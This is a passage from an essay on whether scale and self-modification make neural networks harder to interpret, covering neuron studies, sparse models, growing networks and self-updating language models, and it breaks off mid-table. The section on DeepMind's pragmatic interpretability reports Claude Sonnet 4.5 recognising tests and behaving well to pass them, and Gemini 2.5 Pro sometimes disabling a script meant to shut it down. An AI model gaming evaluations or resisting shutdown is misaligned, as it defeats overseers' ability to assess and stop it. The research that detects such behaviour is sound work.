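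Partial knowledge may also be enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap steered a model's behaviour using individual neurons about as well as with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model, and helped show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem only to hide it. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which people can use without understanding how they work.

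## Whether larger models are harder to understand

Step 3 of the argument, that larger networks are harder to understand than smaller ones, doesn't follow from size alone, since a long telephone directory is no harder to understand than a short one. A larger model might be harder to understand because its individual parts are harder to interpret, so that people struggle to say what a single neuron does. More parts might matter at once, so that an explanation of one word of output has to mention more of them. Or the parts might interact more, so that a list of what each one does explains less of the whole. One of these difficulties can increase while another decreases, and most studies measure only one of them.

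### How readable each neuron is

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the first large survey of neurons in language models, seemed to support step 3. It used models to score how readable neurons are. An "explainer" model received text along with a neuron's activity on each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then simulated the neuron from the description alone, and the score measured how well the simulation matched the real activity (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). OpenAI reported that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that the technique worked poorly for larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

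A low score can mean that the neuron is hard to describe or that the explainer is bad at describing it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. Tigges and colleagues have since found that AI agents described neurons in a model with 35 billion weights well enough for a judge to predict from the descriptions when the neurons fire. The tests differ, but this suggests that the poor scores of 2023 had more to do with the tools than with the model's size.

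*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found little difference between nine image networks in how well people could predict what activates a unit. (A unit here is usually a set of neurons that detect the same thing in different parts of an image.) The study tested people instead of a language model. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely did, then picked which of two new pictures activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network with the cat-and-car neuron.

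Larger networks were no easier to understand, but they weren't much harder either. The networks covered a narrow range of sizes, from 6.8 million to 89 million weights. Cammarata later covered a 300-fold range and found that neurons became more specific as networks grew. The 80% figure also makes every network look easier to understand than it is, because the new pictures were the most extreme available. Accuracy dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme ones.

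### Neurons that recur in different models

More recent evidence suggests that neurons in language models divide into two groups as the models grow. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same text through pairs of separately trained models and compared the activity of every neuron in one model with that of every neuron in the other. They called two neurons Rosetta neurons if each was the other's best match. Rosetta neurons are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run, since two networks developed them independently.

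The number of Rosetta neurons, R, follows a simple law:

R = c × N^α

N is the total number of neurons, c is a constant, and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion weights, and N rose from about 40,000 to 2 million, a 50-fold increase. With α = 0.6, R grows by 50^0.6, or about 10 times, so the share of Rosetta neurons falls to a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks showed no such trend.

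Rosetta neurons also become more selective in larger models, so each one mainly affects the probability of a few particular words. One Rosetta neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights could pick out nearly all the JavaScript in a mixed collection of code. The other neurons stay unselective at every size. In image networks, they became less likely to have a single coherent subject as the networks grew, based on an AI's ratings.

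Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as the result of a limited budget. Rank all the concepts that a network could represent by how much they help it to predict, and suppose that the concept at rank r has a value of r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Let sᵣ be how cleanly a single neuron captures that concept. The best network is the one that maximises

Σ r^(−β) × log(1 + sᵣ), with Σ sᵣ no larger than κN

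The logarithm means that cleaning up an already clean concept brings less and less benefit. The budget κN grows in proportion to the number of neurons. At the best allocation, a little extra cleanliness has to be worth the same for every concept that gets any, which gives

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to some cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. These values add up to a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. Since the total has to equal κN, r₀ grows as N^(1/β). With β = 5/3, doubling the number of neurons gives only about 1.5 times as many clean concepts, because much of the extra budget goes into making the most valuable concepts cleaner still.

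This calculation assumes that there are always more concepts than neurons, which is the superposition hypothesis that Cammarata disputes. Low selectivity is also weak evidence that a neuron is hard to understand. A neuron that handles grammar might slightly change the probability of thousands of words and still have a simple function. If the pattern holds, a larger model has more neurons that are easy to understand and a much larger number that aren't. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, an earlier study of seven models, also found mixed results. Larger models represented each concept with fewer neurons on average, but some concepts didn't follow this trend.

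### How many neurons matter at once

In November 2026 inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs for each token. The study covered 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron is available for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The test switches off the weakest neurons in each layer, as Tigges and colleagues did, to find the smallest share that must stay on to keep the rise in loss within their figure of 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.00 can rise to at most 2.058.

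In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them:

| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

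The smallest Gemma 3 model needs 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. Dividing the number needed by the share gives the total:

14,000 / 0.379 ≈ 37,000 neurons in the smallest model

286,000 / 0.215 ≈ 1,330,000 neurons in the largest model

The total therefore grows 36-fold. The share falls to 0.57 of its earlier value, so the number needed grows about 20-fold (36 × 0.57).

The families look more alike after adjusting for the range of model sizes in each. Gemma 3's largest model is 100 times the size of its smallest, while Granite's is only 4 times. Each doubling in model size multiplies the number of neurons needed by about 1.6 in Gemma 3, 1.5 in Qwen3, 1.3 in OLMo and 1.2 in Granite. Size isn't the only influence, since the Granite model with 2 billion weights needs more neurons per token than the OLMo model with 7 billion.

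The trend is less clear for mixture-of-experts models. The router narrows the choice of neurons before the test begins, so the share of neurons these models need is hard to compare with the share dense models need. When inneratom-ai compared two mixture-of-experts Granite models, with 1 and 3 billion weights, the larger one needed more neurons, but mostly because it had more layers.

A fixed percentage limit may also be stricter for some model sizes than for others. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase is a smaller absolute rise for them, and they may have to keep more neurons to stay within it. But as Bushnaq warned, a given rise is worse when loss is already low. Repeating the study with several limits would show how much the trend depends on the limit chosen.

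The falling share is not very surprising, because large models can contain many idle neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) examined a family of models with up to 66 billion weights. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text.

The rising number is the best evidence for step 3, because it means that more goes on inside a larger model for every token it processes. But the smallest Gemma 3 model already uses 14,000 neurons per token, far more than anyone can keep in mind. If people can't understand a model because too many of its parts are active, then models became too complex to understand long before they reached their present size.

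### How much the parts interact

The number of possible interactions between neurons grows much faster than the number of neurons. With 14,000 neurons there are about 98 million pairs, and with 286,000 there are about 41 billion, more than 400 times as many. These are upper limits, since most pairs may interact very little. Finding out which pairs do interact is much harder than counting them, and researchers seem to have compared interaction across model sizes far less than the other two quantities.

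Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found such interactions in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions, particularly how it gets from the right answer to the letter that labels it. They couldn't compare this with a smaller version of the model, because the smaller versions lacked the skill. The version with 7 billion weights picked the right letter out of four 26% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model did so 68% of the time.

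Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and one block of neurons, or 5,200 components in all. The researchers used techniques developed on much smaller models to find 45 components that accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. The result was encouraging, but each block contains thousands of neurons, so the count of 45 isn't comparable with the counts for Gemma 3.

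A component's direct effect was also a poor guide to how much it mattered. When Lieberum and colleagues changed a component's output and let the rest of the model react, the two components with the strongest direct effects had a much smaller effect than expected. The researchers suspected that later layers were adjusting the result. Another head mattered mostly because the heads that choose the letter depended on it. A list of the 45 components and their direct effects would not show these interactions. The findings are good evidence that interactions matter in a large model, but they don't show that interactions matter more there than in a small one.

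### Models with most of their connections removed

OpenAI tried to reduce the interactions themselves. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model has only a few connections, so it can directly affect only a few others.

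The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it well. To find it, they held as many neurons and other small parts as possible at their average activity while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, equivalent to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting its connections. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

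The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the quotation, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Researchers understood one model's circuit for closing brackets well enough to predict a mistake that nobody had seen before. The circuit estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and very long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability.

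In a model with a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. In this case a larger model is easier to understand, so step 3 can't be a general law about size. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the leading ones. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

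A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), applied the idea to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of dense models. In a dense model, the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute something different to each.

### The range of inputs

Most of these successes involve a narrow set of inputs. testingthewaters argued in November 2026 that the inputs determine how hard a model is to interpret. People want to understand models largely because models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things in new situations, so an explanation that only covers familiar text leaves out the cases that matter most. testingthewaters suggested tests that include strings known to confuse a model and documents that developers emphasise in training.

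Lieberum and colleagues found that the heads in Chinchilla that choose the answer letter seem to look for something like "the nth item in a list", which the researchers could represent with only three numbers. This explained the heads' behaviour well when the options were labelled A to D, but only partly when the labels were random letters, even though the network was the same. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit also had 41 connections to the rest of their model, and the task used only nine. The other 32 presumably do something on other inputs.

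This supports the argument, but the network still determines which inputs need separate explanations. If a small model can only guess the answers to physics problems, there is little to explain. A larger model may use a different method for each kind of problem. Larger models could therefore be harder to understand mainly because they can do more things.

### Letting AI agents do the reading

The number of neurons would matter less if people didn't have to study each one. Someone who spent ten minutes on each neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 110 years. Machines can do this work quickly and cheaply. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with its method, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. OpenAI argued in 2023 that such explanations would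 improve as the models writing them improved.

AI agents can also investigate particular questions. Shone and Dunlap used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to help choose neurons for their safety experiments. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) describes a future system that might help a user whose medical model attributes a cough after a long flight to a lung infection. The agent would examine the model's features and report that those for lung infection were very active, while those for air travel and jet lag were inactive. If the user asked, it would then adjust the relevant features to improve the model's answers to similar questions.

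In that example, the explanation seems to count as human comprehension even though a machine found it, because the user can understand the report and test it by asking the question again with more emphasis on the flight. But the user has understood only one answer, and might read a thousand such reports without being able to predict what the model will do next.

It's different if the explanation is too large for people to follow. Suppose an agent combined a million descriptions of neurons into an accurate account of a model and used that account to answer people's questions. People would have a very useful instrument, but the model would still be opaque to them in Humphreys's sense, because they wouldn't know which of its elements were relevant. At most, the agent would understand the model. Step 2 would then be true of humans but would matter much less in practice.

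People would also have to trust the agent, which is itself a neural network. GPT-4's most confident descriptions were often wrong, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that a system for putting a model's activity into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to report. The best protection is to test explanations independently of the agent, such as by using them to predict a mistake, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists. They also suspect that a lack of good basic units for describing a network is the main thing holding automated interpretability back, in which case more agents won't be enough.

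### DeepMind's narrower questions

Another response to scale is to aim for partial understanding. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses practical problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI and uses test tasks to measure its progress.

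The team made the change partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which it had spent much of 2024 studying. It had judged them by how accurately they copied a model's activity, but found it hard to say what a better copy meant for understanding. It learned more from practical tests. The team had predicted that detectors built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

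Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains the new approach with an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had learned something important about a very large model without explaining most of what it does.

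The team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, although its behaviour looked like resistance. When the researchers told it clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

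Neither investigation required anyone to go through the model's neurons, so both avoided the problem of size. But the team's change of direction is only weak evidence that full understanding is impossible. The team thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, but doesn't rule it out with more time and investment. It also expects that very powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, which is a reason to prefer quicker results even if the slower work would eventually succeed.

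*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this approach will crowd out understanding. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and if the results have to beat those of easier methods that don't look inside, researchers will keep whatever performs best, even if something else would have explained more. A commenter on DeepMind's post similarly argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may lead to the most important insights, and wants some of the field to continue with it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

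The critics are right that narrow questions can miss problems nobody suspects. Anthropic's researchers could subtract test awareness only once they suspected it was affecting the results. The DeepMind team partly agrees. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it recommends simpler methods when researchers know what they are looking for, but still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful way to discover things they don't expect.

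## Networks that change their own wiring

The models in the last two sections were frozen, so researchers could study them for as long as they liked. Step 4 of the argument is about systems that keep changing themselves. How hard such a system is to follow probably depends on whether its activity, its weights or its wiring changes.

A network's activity is the set of numbers its neurons output for the current input. It changes with every word a chatbot reads and does not permanently change the model. Weights change during training and, in a few systems, afterwards. People normally choose the wiring, meaning the neurons and the connections between them, before training begins. A network that changes its own wiring is self-adapting in the most literal sense.

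The boundary between weights and wiring is a little blurry, because a connection with a weight of zero does nothing. A network that already has every possible connection can imitate rewiring by moving weights to and from zero, but it can't imitate adding neurons once all its existing ones are in use. Xie (2026) argues in *SoftModel* that the wiring determines a set of functions, and that training can only move the network around inside that set. If the world changes so that the right function lies outside the set, training can't reach it. This matters less for a large network, whose set is enormous. But in Xie's strongest example, a network that predicts house prices and has no input for flood risk can't learn about floods, however many weights it has.

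### Maps that add units

Kohonen's self-organising map moves a fixed number of units among the data. A later version, the growing self-organising map, usually starts with only four units. For each input, the program finds the closest unit and adds the distance between them to that unit's running total of error. When the total for a unit at the edge of the map passes a threshold, the program adds new units in the free places beside it.

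Growing neural gas, which Bernd Fritzke introduced in 1995, has no grid at all. It starts with two linked units, and for each input the program does the following:

1. It finds the closest and second-closest units and links them. If they already have a link, it resets the link's age to zero.
2. It adds to the closest unit's error and moves that unit and its linked neighbours towards the input.
3. It makes the closest unit's other links older, then deletes links past an age limit and units with no links left.
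4. After every so many inputs, it adds a unit between the one with the largest error and that unit's worst-performing neighbour.

If the inputs describe a shop's customers and a new kind of customer starts coming in, the nearest unit will match them poorly. Its error accumulates, and the network soon adds a unit closer to them. None of the settings shrinks over time, so the network can keep doing this for as long as data arrive.

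Networks that rewire themselves in use have therefore existed for about thirty years. This one is easy to understand because each unit stands for a typical customer and the links show which types are similar. However, it only maps its data and doesn't perform tasks such as driving a car or writing sentences.

### Evolution and development

In 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a method for breeding networks that perform tasks. It starts with a population of very small networks. Random mutations change a weight, add a connection or add a neuron, and the better networks become the parents of the next generation. The wiring grows more complex over the generations, but each individual network's wiring stays fixed during its lifetime, like a chatbot's.

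A neural developmental program works more like an embryo. Every unit follows the same learned rule, which uses only local information to determine how the network grows around it. This growth usually happens in an initial phase, after which the network learns its task with fixed wiring (Jia and Zhou, 2025, *Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity*). A 2024 extension lets the network add and remove connections throughout its life, in response to local activity and a reward signal. It still depends on growth rules that its makers optimised beforehand, and it does little pruning.

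### Growing a neuron where training can't settle

Jia and Zhou's own network, SMGrNN for short, starts with inputs connected straight to outputs and no neurons in between. Backpropagation corrects the weights as usual. A separate program edits the wiring, and it has no access to the network's error. It uses only the last 100 corrections to each connection, from which it calculates their mean μ and their standard deviation σ, a measure of how much they vary. A connection counts as unstable if zero lies in the range

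μ − 0.5σ to μ + 0.5σ

If a connection has a mean correction of 0.0002 and a σ of 0.001, the range runs from −0.0003 to 0.0007, which includes zero. Training keeps pushing this weight up and then down again, perhaps because a single connection can't meet conflicting demands. With a mean of 0.0008 and the same σ, the range would run from 0.0003 to 0.0013. The program leaves that connection alone because training is moving its weight mostly in one direction.

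The paper adds a second condition, that (σ/|μ|)² must exceed 0.1. With these settings it looks redundant, because any connection that meets the first condition has σ at least twice |μ|, so the square is at least 4. Yet Jia and Zhou report that raising the 0.1 threshold makes the final networks much smaller, so their program may not match the published formula exactly.

The program adds a new neuron h alongside an unstable connection from neuron i to neuron j, creating the path i → h → j. It keeps the original connection and gives the new path very small weights, so the network's behaviour hardly changes at first. The program also adds a few connections at random about a quarter of the time, or whenever it finds no unstable ones.

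Every 30 steps, the program deletes a random 80% of the connections whose weight is within 0.1 of zero and whose mean correction is within 0.0001 of zero. These connections do little and have stopped learning. A neuron disappears when it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing connections.

Jia and Zhou tested the method on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The network learned each one by copying an expert network with 2,048 hidden neurons. These are averages over ten runs, and higher scores are better:

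| Task | Score with growth | Score with fixed wiring | Weights with pruning | Weights without pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 498 | 490 | 84 | 6,128 |
| Acrobot | −94 | −96 | 119 | 6,761 |
| LunarLander | 208 | 146 | 140 | 16,707 |

The networks with fixed wiring had no hidden neurons, so CartPole and Acrobot barely need any. Growth helped more on LunarLander, mostly by making bad runs rarer. The fixed networks' scores varied about four times as much from run to run as the grown networks' scores. But an ordinary network with twice as many weights scored slightly higher than the grown one.

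Without pruning, the networks ended up 57 to 119 times larger and scored about the same. Most of the growth was therefore unnecessary, and the small final sizes are mainly due to pruning. Jia and Zhou also conclude that a network's size follows the difficulty of its task, but the evidence is mixed. LunarLander is the hardest of the three tasks, yet its networks gained 34 neurons on average, while Acrobot's gained 35. When Jia and Zhou replaced the formula that turns slopes into corrections with another common one, the CartPole network grew to about 815 neurons instead of 30 and scored slightly lower. Size seems to depend on the training settings at least as much as on the task.

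On the same problems, NEAT found good networks for CartPole and Acrobot, a neural developmental program did so much less reliably, and neither consistently did well on LunarLander. SMGrNN had an advantage in this comparison because it received the expert's answer at every step, whereas the other two methods had to work from the results of whole attempts.

### FlowGenesis and SoftModel

SMGrNN changes its wiring only during training, and so did the networks in the main experiments of Kazanskii (2026), in *FlowGenesis*. There the trigger is a neuron's activity rather than the corrections to its weights. The program averages each neuron's activity over a batch of 128 examples and compares it with the batch before:

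flux = |average activity in this batch − average activity in the last batch|

If a neuron's flux stays above 0.25, the program splits the neuron in two. The copy gets nearly the same incoming weights, and the pair share the outgoing weights equally. Neurons with persistently low flux and low activity are candidates for deletion.

On photographs of clothing, networks that began with 20, 40, 80 and 160 neurons all ended with between 51 and 62 on average, and all reached about 87% accuracy. On news articles and small colour photographs, networks ended at similar sizes, between 57 and 64 neurons. The threshold largely determines the final size, so these results don't show that each network found the size its task required. When Kazanskii lowered the threshold from 0.25 to 0.15, the clothing networks grew to about 155 neurons, and when he raised it to 0.45, they shrank to about 20.

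The choice of which neurons to split also mattered less than one would expect. Splitting the eligible neurons with the *lowest* flux first gave networks of about the same size and accuracy. Splitting neurons at random, with no threshold, gave 141 neurons and slightly higher accuracy, 87.9% against 87.0%. Flux seems useful for limiting growth, but there is little sign that it identifies the neurons most worth splitting.

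Xie's SoftModel is meant to grow while people are using it. Its trigger resembles Jia and Zhou's:

instability = 1 − (size of the average correction) / (average size of the corrections)

The instability is 0 if every correction to a neuron's weight is +0.01, and close to 1 if the corrections alternate between +0.01 and −0.01. This score only suggests where to add neurons. The new neurons start with outgoing weights of zero, so they don't alter the output at first. In the version that worked best, the copy with the new neurons then trains alongside the model in use, and replaces it only after scoring higher on data kept out of training.

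In one test, the number of categories gradually rose to about 400. The network grew from about 12,000 weights to about 57,000, excluding the output layer, through 15 to 19 replacements per run. In four of five runs, it eventually overtook a network that stayed at the original size, which is unsurprising because it was larger. A fairer test used handwritten digits, introduced two at a time, to compare the growing network with one that had the maximum size from the start. The growing network reached 58% accuracy, while the fixed-size network reached 75%.

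Xie's most interesting result is probably that there was no practical way to tell in advance whether extra neurons would help. An early version of the rule used a prediction to decide when to add them, and on a task that wasn't changing it made eight additions, all of which turned out to be mistakes. The system had to add neurons first and check afterwards whether they helped.

### Are grown networks harder to understand?

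These studies mostly measure scores and sizes, and provide little evidence about whether people can understand the finished networks. There is some reason to expect that they can, because somebody wrote the growth rules, as Ashby's argument would suggest. This makes it possible to find out why any given neuron appeared, and SoftModel also logs every change. But knowing why a neuron appeared isn't enough to work out what it does now. For example, a log entry might show that a neuron was added because the corrections to a connection were cancelling out, but that neuron could since have taken on any role.

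SMGrNN's finished networks also contain loops and connections that skip ahead, so signals don't pass through them layer by layer. Their 84 to 140 weights would fit on a page, but small size doesn't guarantee that people can understand a network, as Thompson's evolved circuit showed.

The best direct comparison uses networks that draw pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred images by choosing the ones they liked, and a version of NEAT produced the variations. Each image came from a small network that takes the position of a dot and outputs its colour. Since position is the only input, each neuron's activity can be drawn as a picture, so anyone can see what that neuron contributes. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared a network that visitors had bred to draw a skull with one they trained by gradient descent to draw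 the same skull.

The two networks produce skulls that look identical, but they are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons control the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, 12 layers show irregular patches before symmetry appears at the output, and changing a weight only distorts the picture.

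Here the network that grew is by far the easier one to understand, but growth may not be the reason. Kumar and colleagues attribute this more to the open-ended search, in which visitors had no target and followed whatever looked interesting. They expect evolution towards one fixed goal to produce much the same disorder as gradient descent. The evolved network's sparse wiring may also have helped. Gradient descent couldn't reproduce the skull on that wiring, so they had to give the trained network more connections.

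Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found in *Are UFOs Real?* that a network can become orderly without growing. They trained a second network to compress the activity of the first, and penalised the first whenever its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular neurons than one trained normally. The same penalty helped a transformer learn division on a clock with 97 hours, a close relative of the clock addition that Nanda and colleagues explained. The transformer began to solve new cases correctly after about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Faster learning doesn't prove that people would find the network easier to read, but together the two studies suggest that orderliness depends more on what the search or training rewards than on whether the wiring grew.

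### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

One well-known adaptive network was built so that people could inspect it. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network kept a car in its lane with 19 control neurons, which have 253 connections and take in 32 features of the road. Its design is loosely based on the 302-neuron nervous system of a worm.

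It is adaptive because the speed at which each neuron responds depends on its input. If x is a neuron's activity, the rate at which it changes is

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f)x + fA

Here τ and A are constants, and f depends on the incoming signals. The neuron takes roughly 1/(1/τ + f) to respond. If τ is one second, the response takes one second when f is 0 and a fifth of a second when f is 4, so the same neuron can respond slowly on a straight road and quickly in a bend.

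These are all changes in the network's activity. Its weights and wiring stay the same while the car drives. Studying it can show whether people can understand a network whose neurons keep changing how they respond, but not whether they could understand one that rewires itself.

It seems that researchers can understand what individual neurons do in some of these networks, at least to a degree. In MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, Ramin Hasani, one of the designers, says that the team could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. The earlier *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) took the circuit behind a worm's reflex to a tap, kept its wiring and retrained it to balance a pendulum. One group of neurons stopped the pendulum falling to the left, and another stopped it falling to the right. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018)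 used the same circuit to park a small robot. Two neurons changed their response speed much more than the others during the manoeuvre, and the researchers could explain roughly what individual neurons contributed.

However, the 19 neurons are only the last part of the system. A separate network first turns the camera picture into the 32 features, and the two networks together have 75,000 trainable parameters. Most of these must belong to the image network, since the control network has only 253 connections. If the car mistook a shadow for the edge of the road, the explanation might well be in the image network.

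Networks with few neurons can be hard to understand too. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) warns that even in compact networks, a behaviour can be spread over many neurons in a tangled way. Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, compared several types of neuron on the same driving task, with 19 neurons in every network. They measured how closely the neurons' activity followed the steering, on a scale from 0 to 1. In winter conditions the averages ranged from 0.32 to 0.77.

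Networks in which the input affects how quickly a neuron forgets its previous state produced the smoothest activity, which also matched the road most closely. The more adaptive neurons were easier to interpret here, contrary to what step 4 would predict. The measure is crude, though, because a neuron that merely passed on the steering command would score very well without helping to explain the network's decisions.

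### What this means for large models

Xie writes that neural systems are almost always trained first and then used with their weights and wiring fixed. Xie is describing common practice, not reporting a survey, and companies keep many details of their systems secret, so it is unconfirmed whether any large model in use grows its own wiring. The growing networks in this section don't settle the question, because even the largest, one of Kazanskii's, had only about two million weights, and Kazanskii has not yet tried FlowGenesis on a transformer. Routers in mixture-of-experts models send each token through different neurons, but those neurons and their connections already exist, so only the activity changes.

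These small experiments show that a simple local rule can add and remove neurons without the network growing for ever, and that a network with grown wiring can be very orderly inside. They can't show that growth would be worthwhile in a large model. Adding neurons helps when a network has too few, and large models can already contain many idle ones.

They also can't show that people could keep up. On the colour photographs, FlowGenesis added about 1,200 neurons per run, deleted at least as many, and finished with about 60. A patient researcher could look at all 1,200. At the same ratio of added neurons to final neurons, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 neurons, would add about nine million. There is no particular reason to think the ratio would hold, but a network can clearly replace a great many neurons while its total stays steady.

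SoftModel's safeguards also depend on its small size. Xie says that retraining on all the stored data, saving every version and testing grown copies are affordable for a model measured in kilobytes but would be expensive for one measured in gigabytes. Storage is probably the smallest of these expenses, since 19 copies of a 54 GB model would take only about a terabyte. Training a second copy of a very large model each time it might need to grow would cost far more.

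## Language models that change their own weights

Growing new neurons in a large language model would take a lot of computation, but changing the weights it already has can take fairly little. Some methods train the model a little more while people are using it, and others build in a part whose weights change as the model reads. In November 2026, two groups had models write changes to their own weights without any training.

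### How a frozen model adapts

A chatbot with frozen weights adapts only through the text it reads, so developers use saved notes to carry facts, such as a user's peanut allergy, from one conversation to the next. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT stores details about its users and that Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code saves notes on their preferences and feedback.

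Users can read and delete notes, and a company that relies on them can serve millions of people with a single set of weights. But the model has to reread a note each time it needs the information, and some things are hard to put in a note. A note can record that someone prefers metric units, but it can't easily make the model good at a language it has never seen.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a frozen model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new lasting ones. The comparison fits the weights well, but a chatbot with saved notes can keep new information outside them, as a person with amnesia can in a diary.

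It is unconfirmed whether any leading chatbot updates its weights as people use it. Some narrower products, such as MVTec's industrial image-recognition software, offer continual learning (Automation World, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, 2026).

### Training on the task at hand

Test-time training temporarily changes a model's weights to suit one task. In a test called ARC, for example, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A program makes extra examples by rotating and reflecting the grids, then briefly trains the model on them. After the model answers, the program restores the original weights.

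The training usually keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to add to them. If W is a table of weights, the program trains two thin tables, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, B could be 4,096 by 16 and A 16 by 4,096. The program then trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

Test-time training can make a large difference. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) gave eight ARC puzzles to a model with 1 billion weights. It solved none using only the examples in its input, but solved all eight after test-time training with settings that people had chosen. The researchers had picked puzzles that this kind of training could solve, which makes the perfect score less impressive.

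### SEAL writes its own lessons

Test-time training lets people decide what the model practises on. In SEAL, the system that Zweiger and colleagues built, the model decides. For learning facts, it works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it. If the passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work, the list might say that work began in 1924.
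2. A short training run on the list changes the weights.
3. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers repeat this with several lists and train the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

They tested a model with 7 billion weights on passages from SQuAD, a collection of texts with questions. These are the percentages of questions it answered correctly after training on one passage or on 200 together:

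| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
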